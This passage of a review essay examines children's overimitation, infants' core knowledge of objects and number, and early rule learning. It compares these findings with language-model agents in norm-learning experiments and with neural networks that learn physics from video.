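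Kenward and colleagues (2011) asked 5-year-olds who were about to perform an unnecessary action why they were going to do it. Only 10% gave a reason based on how the object worked, and the other 90% could not justify the action. This result counts against the explanation that children copy unnecessary actions because they mistakenly believe the actions are necessary, but it does not show that the children had learned a norm.

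Some evidence still supports the explanation that children copy unnecessary actions because they mistakenly believe the actions are needed. Children copy an unnecessary action more often if it touches the container that holds the reward, and it is not clear why contact should matter if they are following a norm or seeking friendship. Frick and colleagues gave 131 French and German children, aged 9 and 10, a bottle with a sticker in a small bucket at the bottom. The children could get the bucket out by bending a pipe-cleaner into a hook. After a first attempt, they watched a video. Some saw an adult make a useless loop at one end of the pipe-cleaner and then a hook at the other. The rest saw the adult lay a string around the bottle and then make the hook. Of the 131 children, 74 copied the useless action. They did so more often if the adult had used one tool for both steps, and also if their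 own first attempt had failed.

Frick and colleagues think that when a tool obviously works, children find whatever else the adult does with it more credible. This is plausible, but the two groups also saw different useless actions. Children could mistake a loop at the end of a hook for a handle, but not a string around a bottle. The effect of failure could also have another explanation, because the researchers did not decide which children would fail, and those who failed may have differed from the rest in other ways.

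Testing children who already know an efficient method helps separate mistaken belief from the wish to affiliate as reasons for copying. Nielsen and Blank (2011) had two adults show 4- and 5-year-olds how to open the same box, one efficiently and the other with extra steps. The children were more likely to use the inefficient method when the adult who had demonstrated it was in the room. If they had copied the extra steps only because they mistakenly thought them necessary, it would not have mattered which adult was present.

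To separate the effect of norms from that of mistaken beliefs, some studies change only the description of the task. An adult introduces the same actions either as a way to open a box or as a named activity ("This is how daxing is done"). Children copy the unnecessary step more after the second description, even though the box works the same way.

The same studies also offer the best test of whether children copy to follow a norm or to affiliate with the adult. After the child's turn, a puppet takes a turn and leaves out the unnecessary step. Kenward (2012) and Keupp and colleagues (2013) found that children often object, telling the puppet that it has made a mistake. They do this when the adult has presented the actions as a convention, but not as a way to open the box. A child who only wanted to be close to the adult would have no reason to care what a puppet does, whereas a child who thought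 there was a rule for everyone would have reason to object.

The norm explanation also has evidence against it. If children copy a useless action because they see it as a convention, they should copy it more often after watching two people perform it together than after watching one person alone. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* (2025) tested this with 101 children aged 3 to 6 in Vienna and Budapest, and found similar rates of copying in both cases. With about 25 children in each of four conditions, the study could have missed a modest difference.

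Direct tests have given little support to the affiliation explanation either. Marsh and colleagues expected children to copy more if the adult looked them in the eye just before the useless action. Eye contact made no difference overall, and it reduced copying among the older children. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois tested whether overimitation was linked to a general preference for one's own kind. Their 16- to 21-month-olds watched videos in which a woman and a small humanoid robot each held up the same plush animal, and then reached for one of two real plush animals that seemed to come from the screen. If the link existed, infants who preferred the woman's toy should have overimitated more. The researchers found no such link (a correlation of −0.12), but the test was unlikely to find one, because the infants rarely overimitated and there was no sign that the task measured a social preference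 (they chose the woman's toy 51% of the time).

Most researchers now accept that several processes lead children to copy unnecessary actions. Marsh and colleagues suggest that mistaken beliefs may matter more before age five and social reasons more afterwards. That would fit the rise in copying with age, since children's growing sensitivity to conventions could add more copying than outgrowing their mistaken beliefs removes.

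### Copying at a cost

If overimitation were automatic, children would copy a useless action just as often when it caused harm. Keupp, Bancken and colleagues (2016) tested this with conditions in which the useless action destroyed a valuable object that belonged to someone else. Children copied the action significantly less in these conditions, and they were also less critical of others who left it out. But even then, they copied more if the adult had presented the actions as a convention, so they seem to have weighed the convention against the damage.

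Children don't always stop copying unnecessary actions when copying has a downside. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois cite a 2023 study by Nielsen and colleagues in which children overimitated even though it meant missing out on a greater reward. Perhaps harm to another person matters more to children than a loss to themselves, or perhaps some detail of the tasks explains the difference.

### From imitation to norms in AI

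AI researchers have used children's copying in several ways. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik described language models as efficient imitation engines that pass on what people already know. They compared the models with children at inventing tools and discovering causes, and argued that children could innovate in ways the models could not yet. The SocialAI School (2023), which drew on the work of developmental psychologists Michael Tomasello and Jerome Bruner, provided small simulated worlds for testing artificial agents on social abilities such as following a pointing gesture or learning a partner's role by imitation. Neither project depended on whether children copy unnecessary actions.

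In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) use overimitation to compare language-model agents with children. They study what they call normative competence, the ability to work out a group's rules from how its members behave and what they punish. They conclude that the agents copy indiscriminately, whereas children copy selectively.

In one experiment, three agents debate difficult multiple-choice questions. Two run on GPT-5 nano and are established members of a community with a hidden rule. The third is a newcomer running on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that does better when it can read the others' reasoning. The rules are deliberately arbitrary so that they could not have appeared in any model's training data. One requires a lightning-bolt emoji in every message, and another requires the invented word "drendal" in place of "and". If the newcomer's last message broke the rule,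 the members answer only "No response", without explaining what it did wrong.

The newcomer mostly failed to learn the rules from a memory of past debates alone, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet in this role. They therefore added a second model that edits the newcomer's messages before it sends them. They tried several designs for this editor:

- One design simply edits the message to match the way the members write.
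- Another reads the members' messages, writes down what the rule seems to be, and then applies it.
- A contrastive design also looks at the newcomer's rejected messages, to see what they lacked.
- A "theory of mind" design estimates what each member believes the rule to be.

When there was only one rule and no distractions, messages followed it about 69% of the time with Gemma 4 31B as the editor, 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 nano.

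Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits of their own, such as always including a star. The community did not enforce these habits, so the newcomer had no need to adopt them. The researchers counted a message as overimitation if it contained any of the habits. Systems that followed the real rule more often also picked up more habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the rule. In one case, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The editor's description of it correctly listed the lightning bolt but added a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

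The last comparison looks worse than it is because of how the results were counted. The example had one rule to follow and three habits to copy. A system that adopted each habit independently in 40% of its messages would show at least one of them in 78%. "Side" is also an ordinary word that can appear by chance.

In one test, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members habits that use up a lot of them. One member opened with a Shakespearean sonnet, which could easily take half the words. Another habit was a run of alliterative sentences from A to Z. Both the newcomer and its editor knew about the limit, so a selective learner should have dropped the sonnets and kept the rule. But accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply in nearly all systems. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, both fell by more than half.

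Wynn and colleagues infer from this fall that the systems kept copying. That is a reasonable guess, particularly because the systems that had copied most before had the largest falls. But long, cluttered transcripts could also make the rule harder to find, and a system that missed the rule would lose access to the others' answers and also do worse on the questions.

### Are the tasks comparable?

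No children took part in *Reading the Room*. The contrast with children comes from the developmental literature, mainly the 2016 study in which copying destroyed someone's property. For several reasons, the two kinds of experiment may not measure the same thing.

The most important difference is in what the learner can see. A child with a transparent box can see that tapping the lid does not release the toy. A newcomer cannot tell from a debate transcript that a lightning bolt opens the conversation and a star does not, because both are arbitrary marks in the messages of agents who are getting along well. The newcomer is more like a child, or a chimpanzee, facing the opaque box, where copying everything is a sensible start and does not count as overimitation under Hoehl and colleagues' definition.

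The newcomer has some evidence for telling the rule from a habit, since both members follow the rule but only one has the habit, and the newcomer can see from the refusals which messages broke the rule. But the first two editor designs make little or no use of the refusals. The prompt for the simplest one asks the model to make the message consistent with the communication patterns in the transcripts, so a model that adds a star because a member uses stars has followed its instructions. The contrastive and theory-of-mind designs are a fairer test, since both compare accepted with rejected messages. They copied fewer habits but still copied some, and the description with the star, "side" and "velmish" came from the theory-of-mind design. The failure is therefore real, but smaller than the overall rates suggest.

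Copying also had different consequences for the children and the agents. The children who held back were sparing another person's belongings. The agents had to save words, so copying was closer to giving up a reward of their own. In the 2023 study by Nielsen and colleagues, children kept copying when it meant giving up a reward for themselves.

Wynn and colleagues also write that children imitate unnecessary actions because they infer that the actions are norms. This is one of the three explanations, and it probably accounts for much of the copying by children over five who have heard the task described as a convention. It is less certain to explain copying by toddlers, or by children who keep tapping a box after everyone has left. If some copying comes from mistaken beliefs about causes, children are less discerning than the comparison assumes.

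An AI assistant that joins a workplace and cannot tell a rule from a colleague's quirk has a problem, regardless of how children behave. But the experiment cannot show that models do worse than children, because nobody has given both the same task.

### NormGym

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used stronger models and a different setting, and found less sign of blind copying. The two papers share two authors, Seokhyun Baek and Gillian Hadfield. A newcomer moves around a simulated café or other public place to complete a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community has one of 50 arbitrary rules, such as never using the left-hand door or moving only on even-numbered turns. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red X that everybody can see. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer has to finish its task in new episodes without breaking the rule.

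Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55% of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it succeeded in 91%, so it mostly struggled with discovering the rule. People reached 88%, but that figure uses the best human performance on each rule, not the average.

To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded merely by copying, Li and colleagues took eight rules on which it had been perfect and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. Nobody was ever punished for lacking the habit. The model stayed perfect on six of the rules but did worse on two that forbade a particular door. In one of those two cases, it treated the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and giving way.

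This is a milder test than the one in *Reading the Room*. It used only rules that the model had already mastered, and the score does not penalise harmless copying. A newcomer that paused after every step would still get a perfect score if it reached its goal in time and used the right door. The result shows that an irrelevant habit seldom kept the model from following the real rule, but not that the model ignored the habit. The models' written beliefs also included rules that had nothing to do with the real one. These made up 43% of the separate rules that Claude Opus 5 listed at the end of learning.

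The models' main weakness in NormGym was almost the opposite of overimitation. Their beliefs improved most after they broke a rule themselves, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they watched others behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, believed that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without punishment, but kept the belief until it was punished for a move of its own. A habitual copier would have paid more attention to what others did, so this result makes it less likely that indiscriminate copying is a general trait of language models. It also makes it more likely that much of the copying in *Reading the Room* is due to its smaller models and to editors that work from examples of how others write.

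A test closer to the transparent-box experiment would show the AI agent that a step is useless. The agent could watch a demonstration of a computing task in which one command creates a file that is never used, and then do the task itself. Researchers could describe the sequence either as a way to get the result or as the way the team does things, and could make the extra command harmless, slow or damaging to someone else's files. They could then compare how these changes affect copying by the agent and by children using a box, without needing a common scale for the overall rate of copying.

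## What infants know about objects and number

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks that children start with some knowledge and that this is why they learn so fast. Her theory of core knowledge is a form of nativism, the view that a capacity is largely built in rather than learned from experience. AI researchers have drawn on her theory in arguing about what knowledge a machine should start with. More recently, they have trained neural networks that learn some of the same knowledge from video.

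### Three claims in one theory

*Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes six systems, which deal with objects, places, number, geometry, agents and social beings. Each gives an infant a few abstract expectations about one kind of thing. The object system, for example, treats objects as solid bodies that move along continuous paths and still exist when out of sight. The number system estimates how many things are in a set. Spelke places these systems between perception and belief. They work automatically, as vision does, but they represent things that nobody can see directly, such as the position of a hidden ball.

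The theory claims that the competence appears early, is specialised for one kind of thing, and is unlearned. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. If a five-month-old looks longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, the competence is present early. But a baby awake for eight hours a day has had about 1,200 hours by then to watch objects, so the competence could have been learned.

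Infants succeed and fail in odd patterns, which is evidence that the systems are specialised. Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod with its middle hidden behind a block. Once the babies lost interest, the experimenters removed the block to show either a whole rod or two pieces with a gap between them. If the two ends had been moving together, the babies had apparently assumed the rod was whole. If the rod had been still, they seemed to assume neither, although an adult would see a single rod.

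Older babies have a similar limitation. Fei Xu and Susan Carey let ten-month-olds watch a toy duck and a shoe come out from opposite sides of a screen, one at a time. When the screen came down, the babies were no more surprised to see one object than two, although they had noticed that the duck and the shoe were different. Spelke concludes that infants track objects by location and motion, not appearance. But a general-purpose learner might come to do the same if motion is the most reliable clue to where one object ends and another begins.

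To test whether the knowledge is unlearned, researchers need newborns, or animals whose experience they can control. The evidence from human newborns is limited. Newborns perceive a partly hidden rod as whole only when it moves in rapid, flickering jumps. They also look longer at a set of shapes that roughly matches the number of syllables they are hearing than at a set that doesn't, but only when the two sets differ in number by about three to one. Spelke herself writes that it is hard to determine whether the number system is innate.

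In *How do babies come to know what babies know?* (2024), Moore and Lewkowicz object that calling core knowledge a product of evolution does not explain how it develops in each baby. Spelke guesses that activity before birth might simulate moving objects, similar to activity seen in fetal mice. Before the mice open their eyes, waves of activity from their retinas resemble the patterns they will see when they move around. Spelke's *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024) answers 25 commentaries, which raised the origins of knowledge among other questions.

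### The drawbridge experiment

Piaget noticed that babies under eight or nine months do not search for an object they have just watched someone hide. He concluded that they do not yet have object permanence, the belief that hidden objects still exist. But a baby might know where the object is but be unable to plan how to get it. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist T. G. R. Bower tried to avoid this problem by recording how babies' eyes followed objects that went behind a screen, and he reported object permanence by five months. According to *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024), other researchers found flaws in his method or could not repeat his findings.

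Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) used looking time instead. They showed 5.5-month-olds a screen that swung through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. Then they put a box in its path, where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees as though the box were not there.

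The babies looked longer at the impossible event, even though the screen was repeating the movement that had already bored them and a simple preference for novelty should have favoured the other event. Baillargeon (1987) replicated the result with 4.5-month-olds, and with those 3.5-month-olds who had lost interest quickly during the first phase. The effect disappeared when the box was absent or out of the screen's way.

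Critics have proposed simpler explanations. Babies sometimes prefer a familiar sight, especially if they have not finished taking it in, and the full swing was the familiar one. They may also prefer it because it contains more movement. Either preference could explain the main result, but both should also appear when the box is out of the way, and the babies showed neither then. The result at 3.5 months is harder to interpret. Babies who lost interest quickly may process events better, but they had also seen fewer swings, so they may still have found the movement worth watching.

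Schöner and Thelen (2006) offered a more complete alternative, a mathematical model of how a baby's interest rises and falls with each new sight. The model includes no understanding of hidden objects, yet it reproduced the drawbridge results, including some puzzling effects of the order in which babies saw the two events. According to the model, small changes in timing or in the number of trials could also change the outcome completely. The drawbridge results alone therefore do not establish that babies have object permanence, though the model does not show that they lack it.

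Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, examined the same question across 76 experiments with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Babies looked longer at an unexpected event than at an expected one, with an effect size of 0.29. The same babies also looked longer at the expected event, which was visually new, than at the last of the repeated events before it, with a similar effect size of 0.24.

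If babies' responses to visual novelty and to unexpected events both came from a simple response to visual change, the same things should influence both. But babies who lost interest faster during the first phase responded more than others to visual novelty, and not to unexpected events. In some of the experiments, such as the drawbridge, the unexpected event also looked more like what the babies had already seen. A preference for the familiar should have made the effect larger in those experiments, and a preference for novelty should have made it smaller, but Kunin and colleagues found no difference between them and the other experiments.

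Tests for publication bias disagreed, and correcting for it lowered the estimate of 0.29 to between 0.17 and 0.23. Infants therefore seem to look longer at unexpected events, by about a quarter on average. However, most of the experiments were about people and other agents, none were the original drawbridge studies, and they tested only 25 babies on average.

### Should researchers stop using the method?

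Stahl and Kibbe (2022), in *Great expectations*, note that thousands of studies have used violation of expectation. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, argues that psychologists should give up the method. It requires two inferences, from longer looking to surprise and from surprise to knowledge, and Paulus considers both weak. Long looks can have other causes, and someone can be surprised without looking longer. The scenes also contain many details, and researchers have to assume that babies attend to the relevant ones. *Infant cognition* (2009) points out that the impossible event is often also the more novel or the more familiar one.

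Paulus is also troubled that children's behaviour shows so little of this knowledge. In an experiment by Spelke and colleagues (1992), 2.5-month-olds watched a ball roll behind a screen towards a wall. They looked longer when the screen went up to show the ball on the far side of the wall, as if it had passed through. Yet Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000) found that two-year-olds who saw a ball drop towards a solid shelf behind a screen tended to search for it under the shelf. Defenders of the method can say that searching is more demanding than looking. Paulus replies that if they explain away every failure like this, no evidence could count against them.

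The two results may be compatible. Noticing that an outcome is odd after seeing it could be easier than working out in advance where a ball must be. If so, the phrase "infants know that objects are solid" overstates what infants know, because they cannot yet use that knowledge to find things.

Margoni and colleagues defend the method, which Baillargeon helped to invent, and acknowledge that their review is not neutral. They agree that longer looking proves nothing until researchers have ruled out simpler explanations. Their best evidence comes from experiments in which two groups of babies see the same test events after learning different things.

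In one of these, 5.5-month-olds watched a toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half. A tall rabbit should have appeared in the window, and the babies looked longer when it did not. Other babies first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, which hinted that one rabbit had gone behind the screen and another had come out. These babies looked no longer at the tall-rabbit event than at the same event with a rabbit too short to reach the window.

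The amount of movement and the look of the test events cannot easily explain this, since both were the same for the two groups. However, the experiment does not rule out that the two rabbits may have changed what felt familiar. Needham and Baillargeon (1993) gave 4.5-month-olds no preliminary trials, so nothing earlier in the session could have made one event more familiar than the other. The babies looked longer when a hand let go of a box in mid-air and it stayed there than when the hand let go of it on a platform. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box.

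Paulus is right that a single looking-time result is weak evidence of what a baby knows, particularly when the scene is complicated, but that isn't a good reason to discard the whole method. The best-supported finding about objects is that babies in their first six months respond differently when hidden objects seem to vanish or solid objects seem to pass through each other. Researchers have found this with many different displays, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all the results. Claims about particular ages are much less secure. The drawbridge result at 3.5 months depends on a subgroup, and the case for newborns depends on a few demanding experiments.

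### Addition and subtraction at five months

Karen Wynn (1992) used the method to test arithmetic. A five-month-old saw a Mickey Mouse doll on a stage. A screen rose to hide it, and a hand visibly added a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the baby saw either two dolls or, because of a hidden trick, only one. Other babies started with two dolls and watched the hand take one away. Both groups looked longer at the wrong number of dolls. In another experiment, babies who had seen one doll added to another looked longer at three dolls than at two. Wynn concluded that humans are born with some arithmetical ability.

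The original evidence was statistically weak. Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019), a post on a blog about the credibility of psychology, points out that the first two experiments only just reached significance, with p-values of 0.046 and 0.047. The second used a one-tailed test, and the usual two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.09.

Babies might also produce Wynn's results without doing any arithmetic. They might prefer to look at the same number of dolls they saw at the start, or at more dolls.

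| Problem | Dolls at the start | Wrong answer | Right answer | Familiarity favours | Liking more dolls favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Wrong answer | Right answer |
| 2 − 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| 1 + 1, second version | 1 | 3 | 2 | Neither | Wrong answer |

Neither preference alone explains all three results, but the two together could if the preference for familiarity is stronger. Moore and Cocas (2006), in *Perception Precedes Computation*, repeated the study and got Wynn's result when they analysed the data her way, but a fuller analysis showed that the boys had not behaved as she would have predicted. However, two other teams gave babies six or eight chances to get used to the displays beforehand, which should have weakened any preference for the familiar, and still found that the babies looked longer at wrong answers.

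Another possibility is that babies keep track of individual objects without counting them. If a baby holds in mind "this doll" and "that doll", a missing one will surprise her even if she has no idea of the number two. Simon, Hespos and Rochat replicated Wynn's result and raised this alternative in *Do infants understand simple arithmetic* (1995). Uller and colleagues (1999) found some support for it. Babies in their study showed the effect if the first doll was on the stage before the screen went up, but not if both dolls went behind a screen that was already there. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but in the second the baby has to imagine both dolls.

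FORRT's *Addition and subtraction by human infants*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the 1995 study and marks it a success, but the wider results are more mixed. *Babies and Math* (Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, 2017) pooled 26 samples from 12 papers, with 550 infants, and found an average effect of 0.34 in the direction Wynn reported. Twenty-two of the samples showed an effect in that direction, but only 12 were statistically significant.

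Christodoulou and colleagues then ran five tests for publication bias and got conflicting results. One suggested that it would take 336 unpublished studies finding no effect to cancel the published one. Another estimated that the true effect was close to zero. They concluded that the bias was probably moderate and the effect probably real.

The data they list give some reason to be more doubtful. The average effect, weighted by sample size, is about 0.18 in the eight samples with more than 30 babies and about 0.44 in the 18 smaller samples. Publication bias would produce this pattern. But four of the eight large samples come from Moore and Cocas, who changed the procedure to test the familiarity explanation, so their method may partly explain the difference.

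The effect was also clear in live puppet shows (0.39) and not statistically significant on computer screens (0.22), although the two figures did not differ reliably. The people handling the dolls necessarily knew whether the outcome would be correct, and none of the papers reports whether they knew the hypothesis. Babies may well look a little longer when a doll is missing or an extra one appears, but it is much less certain that they are adding and subtracting.

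### Telling eight dots from sixteen

*Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants* (2000), by Xu and Spelke, reported that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. Xu and Spelke designed the displays so that babies could not rely on cues that normally go along with number, such as the total area the dots cover. The ratio babies need to tell two quantities apart shrinks as they grow older.

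Smyth and Ansari's *Do infants have a sense of numerosity?* (2020) assessed this literature with a p-curve, which uses only statistically significant results and so is unaffected by how many failures went unpublished. If an effect does not exist, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so about a fifth of them fall below 0.01. If the effect is real and the studies have 80% power, about three quarters do.

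Smyth and Ansari found evidence of a real effect for both small and large numbers. The evidence was weaker for large numbers, where the studies had less power, so Smyth and Ansari called for larger replications. This fits poorly with core knowledge theory, which holds that the approximate number system represents large numbers. The discrimination results are still better supported than the arithmetic results. A p-curve cannot show whether babies are responding to number or to something that varies with it, so answering that question depends on how well each study controlled its displays.

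### Chicks that have never seen an object hidden

Researchers can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches, whereas they can't raise a baby in a world without solid objects. Chicks can walk almost at once, and they imprint, meaning they become attached to a conspicuous object they see early on and try to stay near it. An experimenter can hide that object and see where the chick goes.

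Regolin and Vallortigara (1995) tested chicks that had imprinted on a partly hidden triangle. Given a choice later, the chicks approached a whole triangle in preference to one with a piece missing. Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) raised chicks with a single object and no experience of seeing things hidden. When the object disappeared behind one of two screens, the chicks went to the only one large enough to conceal it. Chicks also seem able to compare small quantities. Rugani and colleagues (2009) let chicks imprint on five identical objects, then moved the objects behind two screens, a few at a time. The chicks tended to go to the screen with more objects behind it.

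Wood and colleagues (2024), a team that included Spelke, raised chicks in chambers with video screens for walls. Some chicks saw thousands of events in which an object moved to a different place while out of sight, and never saw a hidden object stay where it had gone. They still behaved as if hidden objects stay put, like chicks raised with normal events.

This is the strongest evidence for the claim that animals can have knowledge of objects without learning it, and it does not depend on looking times. It also shows that, at least in chicks, the expectation does not simply follow the statistics of what the animal has seen. Other kinds of object knowledge do depend on experience. In earlier work from the same laboratory, chicks needed to see objects move smoothly before they could recognise them well from new angles.

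Inferring what babies know from what chicks know is less certain. Spelke argues that core systems are ancient and shared by many animals, so a chick's knowledge is a guide to ours. But a chick has to follow its mother on its first day, while a human baby is carried for months, so natural selection may have favored inborn knowledge more strongly in chicks.

### From start-up software to a specification

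*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), is the best-known use of these findings in AI. They argued that neural networks of the time relied too much on recognising patterns and needed models of how the world works. One of their proposals was to give machines the "start-up software" that infants have, which includes an intuitive physics and an intuitive psychology. A learner that already expects objects to persist and be solid can learn a new video game faster, because it does not have to discover these facts.

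Lake and colleagues' argument requires only one of Spelke's three claims. They say it doesn't matter whether infants learn the start-up software or are born with it, as long as they have it early enough to help with later learning. They also allow that a machine could acquire it from earlier tasks. The doubts about newborns therefore do little to weaken their proposal. The difference between looking and searching matters more, because the start-up software is supposed to help with planning, and the two-year-olds could not use what they knew to find a ball.

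*Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018) uses core knowledge as a specification for what machines should be able to do. Gunning worked at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and the paper sets out ideas for a programme to give machines common sense. It lists Spelke's systems and charts what children can do with objects, agents and places between birth and 18 months. A machine would have to reach the same milestones, and researchers could test it with the impossible events they show to babies.

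The paper describes a system that "learns from experience, like a child", and does not call for engineers to build the knowledge in. It notes that psychologists disagree about how separate the core systems are, and Gunning advised readers to imagine error bars on the chart. A mistake in the chart would undermine comparisons with children of a given age, but the skills would be just as useful to a robot.

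Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), written when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, includes a similar chart by the psychologist Emmanuel Dupoux. It shows object permanence in the first months, with gravity and inertia later. Contrary to nativism, LeCun takes the sequence as a sign that babies learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and he argues that machines should do the same.

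Each age on such a chart is that of the youngest babies who have passed a test so far, so it depends on which tests researchers have tried. The age for the drawbridge test fell from 5.5 months to 3.5 between 1985 and 1987 because Baillargeon tested younger babies. A late age therefore can't show whether babies learn the concept, whether it matures without learning, or whether nobody has yet found a task simple enough for them.

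*The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning* calls appeals to inborn knowledge heavily contested and recommends the more cautious approach of building biases into AI systems instead. A bias shapes how a learner learns rather than giving it knowledge. Newborns, for instance, look more at patterns with more detail in the upper half, which helps them learn about faces even though they may know nothing about faces at first.

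### Networks that learn physics from video

Researchers can test a network much as they test a baby. They train the network to predict what comes next in a video, then show it a possible and an impossible version of the same scene. The network passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible version.

Piloto and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a model called PLATO on computer-generated videos of simple objects rolling, falling and colliding. They then tested it on five physical concepts, including solidity and the persistence of hidden objects. PLATO passed on all five, and 28 hours of video were enough to produce the effect. But it received each scene already divided into separate objects, and similar models without this division did much worse. The results therefore support building some representation of objects into a model, while showing that a model can learn how objects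 behave.

Garrido and colleagues (2025) at Meta removed even that. Their model, V-JEPA, learned from ordinary videos by predicting masked parts in an abstract internal code instead of pixel by pixel. On IntPhys, which pairs possible and impossible scenes, it picked out the impossible one 98% of the time. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that accept video, scored close to chance. A version trained on about a week of video still did better than chance. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system does not need hardwired core knowledge to develop an understanding of intuitive physics. V-JEPA was much weaker on scenes that depended on solidity or collisions.

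Meta then released a harder test, IntPhys 2 (2025), with more varied and realistic scenes testing permanence, solidity, continuity and whether objects keep their properties. People scored almost perfectly, while most models tested at its release scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The high score on the first benchmark therefore depended partly on its simple scenes.

These results do weaken one argument for nativism, that babies are probably born with object permanence because nobody can see how a learner could get it from experience alone. V-JEPA, a fairly general learner, learned at least part of it from video, with less visual experience than a baby has had by four months. Engineers who want a machine to have these expectations therefore don't need to write them in by hand.

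Babies may learn about objects differently from V-JEPA, because two systems can reach the same result in different ways, as a calculator and a child do when they add. V-JEPA's videos were filmed by people who could already follow objects and kept them in view, whereas a young baby sees blurred scenes from wherever someone has put her down. The network also had some built-in structure, since its designers had chosen what it should predict and in what form.

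A better test is to give an animal and a machine the same experience. Researchers could train a network only on the videos from the 2024 chick study, in which hidden objects always reappeared in a different place. A network that learns by prediction should learn to predict this, so its error should be larger when an object reappears where it disappeared. The chicks saw these events thousands of times and still searched where the object had disappeared.

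## Do seven-month-olds learn abstract rules?

In 1999, the psychologist Gary Marcus and three colleagues reported that seven-month-old babies can learn a pattern from two minutes of nonsense speech and recognise it in new syllables. They argued that the neural networks psychologists were using to model language could not do this because those networks had no way to represent a variable. Two large replications have since failed to find the effect in babies, and researchers have trained neural networks that apply such patterns to new items.

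### The 1999 experiments

Psychologists already knew that eight-month-olds notice which syllables tend to follow which. This helps babies find words in a stream of speech, but grammar requires patterns that also apply to new words. A speaker who has just learned a noun can use it in sentences where she has never heard it. Marcus and colleagues called these patterns "algebraic rules" because they have placeholders, like the x in y = x + 2, that anything of the right kind can fill.

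In the first experiment, 16 babies heard 16 three-syllable strings, three times each. Some babies heard strings with an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and the others heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". Each baby then heard new syllables in both patterns, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". A light flashed to one side of the baby, and a string kept playing for as long as the baby looked towards the light, up to 15 seconds. Babies looked for an average of 9.0 seconds when the string broke the pattern they had heard earlier, and 6.3 seconds when it followed that pattern. Fifteen of the 16 babies looked longer for the strings that broke the pattern.

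The babies might have learned something simpler than an abstract rule. In some ABA strings, the consonants went from voiced to unvoiced and back to voiced (as in "ga ti ga"), and the new strings had the same alternation. A second experiment, with 16 more babies, removed this clue and got the same result in 15 of them. Babies could also have listened only for a doubled syllable, which ABB has and ABA lacks. A third experiment therefore compared AAB with ABB, which both have a doubled syllable, and all 16 babies looked longer when they heard strings that broke the pattern.

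A baby who listened only to the last two syllables could still have passed the third test, since those two match in ABB and differ in AAB. Marcus and colleagues acknowledged this but thought that even noticing a doubled syllable required a rule if the syllables were new. To hear that "fe fe" is a repetition, a listener has to store the first syllable and compare the second with it, whatever the syllable is.

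### Why the network failed

Marcus and colleagues gave the same task to a simple recurrent network, a popular model of language learning. It takes in one syllable at a time and predicts the next, using a copy of its previous internal state as memory. After training, it predicted the familiar strings well but could not distinguish new strings that followed the pattern from those that did not.

In one version of the network, each syllable had its own input unit and its own output unit. Training changes the connections from an input unit only when that unit is active. The syllable "wo" never occurred in training, so the connections from its input unit kept their random starting values. The output unit for "wo" learned to stay off, because "wo" was never the right answer. The network could learn that "ga" follows "ga ti", but this did not help it continue "wo fe".

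Describing each syllable by its phonetic features, such as whether its consonant is voiced, does not solve the problem. It lets the network generalise to a new syllable if the network has learned about the relevant features, but the test syllables in the second and third experiments differed in features that the training strings gave no information about.

Marcus and colleagues concluded that babies learn in two ways, by tracking statistics and by manipulating variables. With the second, babies could learn a rule such as "the third item is the same as the first". Marcus and colleagues did not claim that neural networks in general would fail, and they pointed to less popular designs that did represent variables.

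Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, note that this account describes the rule the babies are supposed to have learned, but not how hearing the syllables leads them to choose that rule over others.

### Replies from the modellers

Many neural-network researchers thought Marcus and colleagues had tested the wrong network, and Alhama and Zuidema review ten networks that others proposed in response. Michiro Negishi kept the simple recurrent network but described syllables by two continuous quantities, vowel height and the place in the mouth where the speaker forms the consonant. This network made larger errors on strings that broke the pattern, which could correspond to the babies' longer looking.

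Marcus replied that Negishi had built a variable into the network. If an input can take any value on a scale, a connection with a weight of 1 will copy that value to the output. Alhama and Zuidema are not convinced, because the network's middle layer transforms the values, so the network cannot copy them directly.

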